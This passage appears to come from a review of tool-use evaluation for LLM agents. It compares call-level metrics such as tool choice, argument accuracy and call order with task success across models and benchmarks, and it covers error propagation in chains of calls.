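| Right order | 0.357 |
| Right categories of tool (F1) | 0.328 |
| Right arguments | 0.193 |

All four correlations are positive but weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for, so the choice of tools accounts for about 13% of the variation in the answers and the arguments for about 4%. The low figure for arguments is surprising, because a wrong value should spoil a calculation. GPT-5.4 had the highest argument accuracy of 17 models, 54.1%, but it scored 23.9% on choosing tools, and 9.8% of its answers were within the accepted margin of error. If the argument score covers only well-chosen calls, as Argument Value Correctness does, that could explain part of the weak correlation.

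The scores agree better with whether the task was done when whole models are compared. Across the 17 models, the overall tool-use score and the share of answers within the margin correlate at about 0.82. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on both, with 59.2 and 22.9%. Banerjee and Lavie found a similar pattern for METEOR, which ranked translation systems much better than it scored sentences. However, the models range from very small to very strong, which makes a high correlation easy to obtain. Models of similar ability can still rank in a different order on the two measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a better tool-use score than GPT-5.5 (48.1 to 45.0) but a smaller share of answers within the margin (15.2% to 21.0%).

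KOPA-Bench allows a rougher comparison, because Kim and colleagues also ran its models on the Berkeley leaderboard. Across the nine models they did not train, success on KOPA-Bench correlates at 0.75 with the leaderboard's multi-turn score, which uses state checks. It correlates at 0.43 with the curated single-turn score and 0.30 with the live one, both of which use AST matching. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, since the 95% interval around 0.43 runs from about −0.3 to 0.85. The pattern may also reflect the tasks more than the scoring, because KOPA-Bench requires chains of calls.

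KOPA-Bench averages its call-level score, Action, over only the tasks that a model solved. The score therefore leaves out the calls made in failed tasks and can't show whether good calls lead to success. GPT-5.1 had the highest Action score, 0.588, and solved 37% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.427 and solved 47%.

In a chain of calls, scores for individual calls agree less with whether the task was done, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scores each call twice, once with a correct history and once with the history the model itself produced. The gap between the two scores measures how much earlier mistakes affect later calls. A benchmark that supplies a correct history at every step misses this effect and can make an agent look more reliable than it is.

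### What call-level scores have in their favour

Call-level scores are easy to compute and repeatable because they require no simulated shop or customer. A fixed matcher also gives the same calls the same score every time, unlike the scorer in LiveMCPBench.

Call-level scores also help show which step of a failed task went wrong, while a state check shows only that the result was wrong. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), which tuned the prompts of role-playing agents for a competition, used call-level accuracy because it gave faster and clearer feedback than leaderboard submissions. Function-name accuracy was 71.4% with partial credit, but argument accuracy was 23.1% under exact match, so the researchers knew to work on the arguments. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports how often an agent chose the right tool but acted on the wrong entity, for example by cancelling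 the wrong meeting.

An evaluation can also score both the calls and the final state. *EnvFactory* (2026) trains agents with a reward that adds two scores, one for matching the reference calls and one for the final database, and subtracts a penalty for long sequences of calls.
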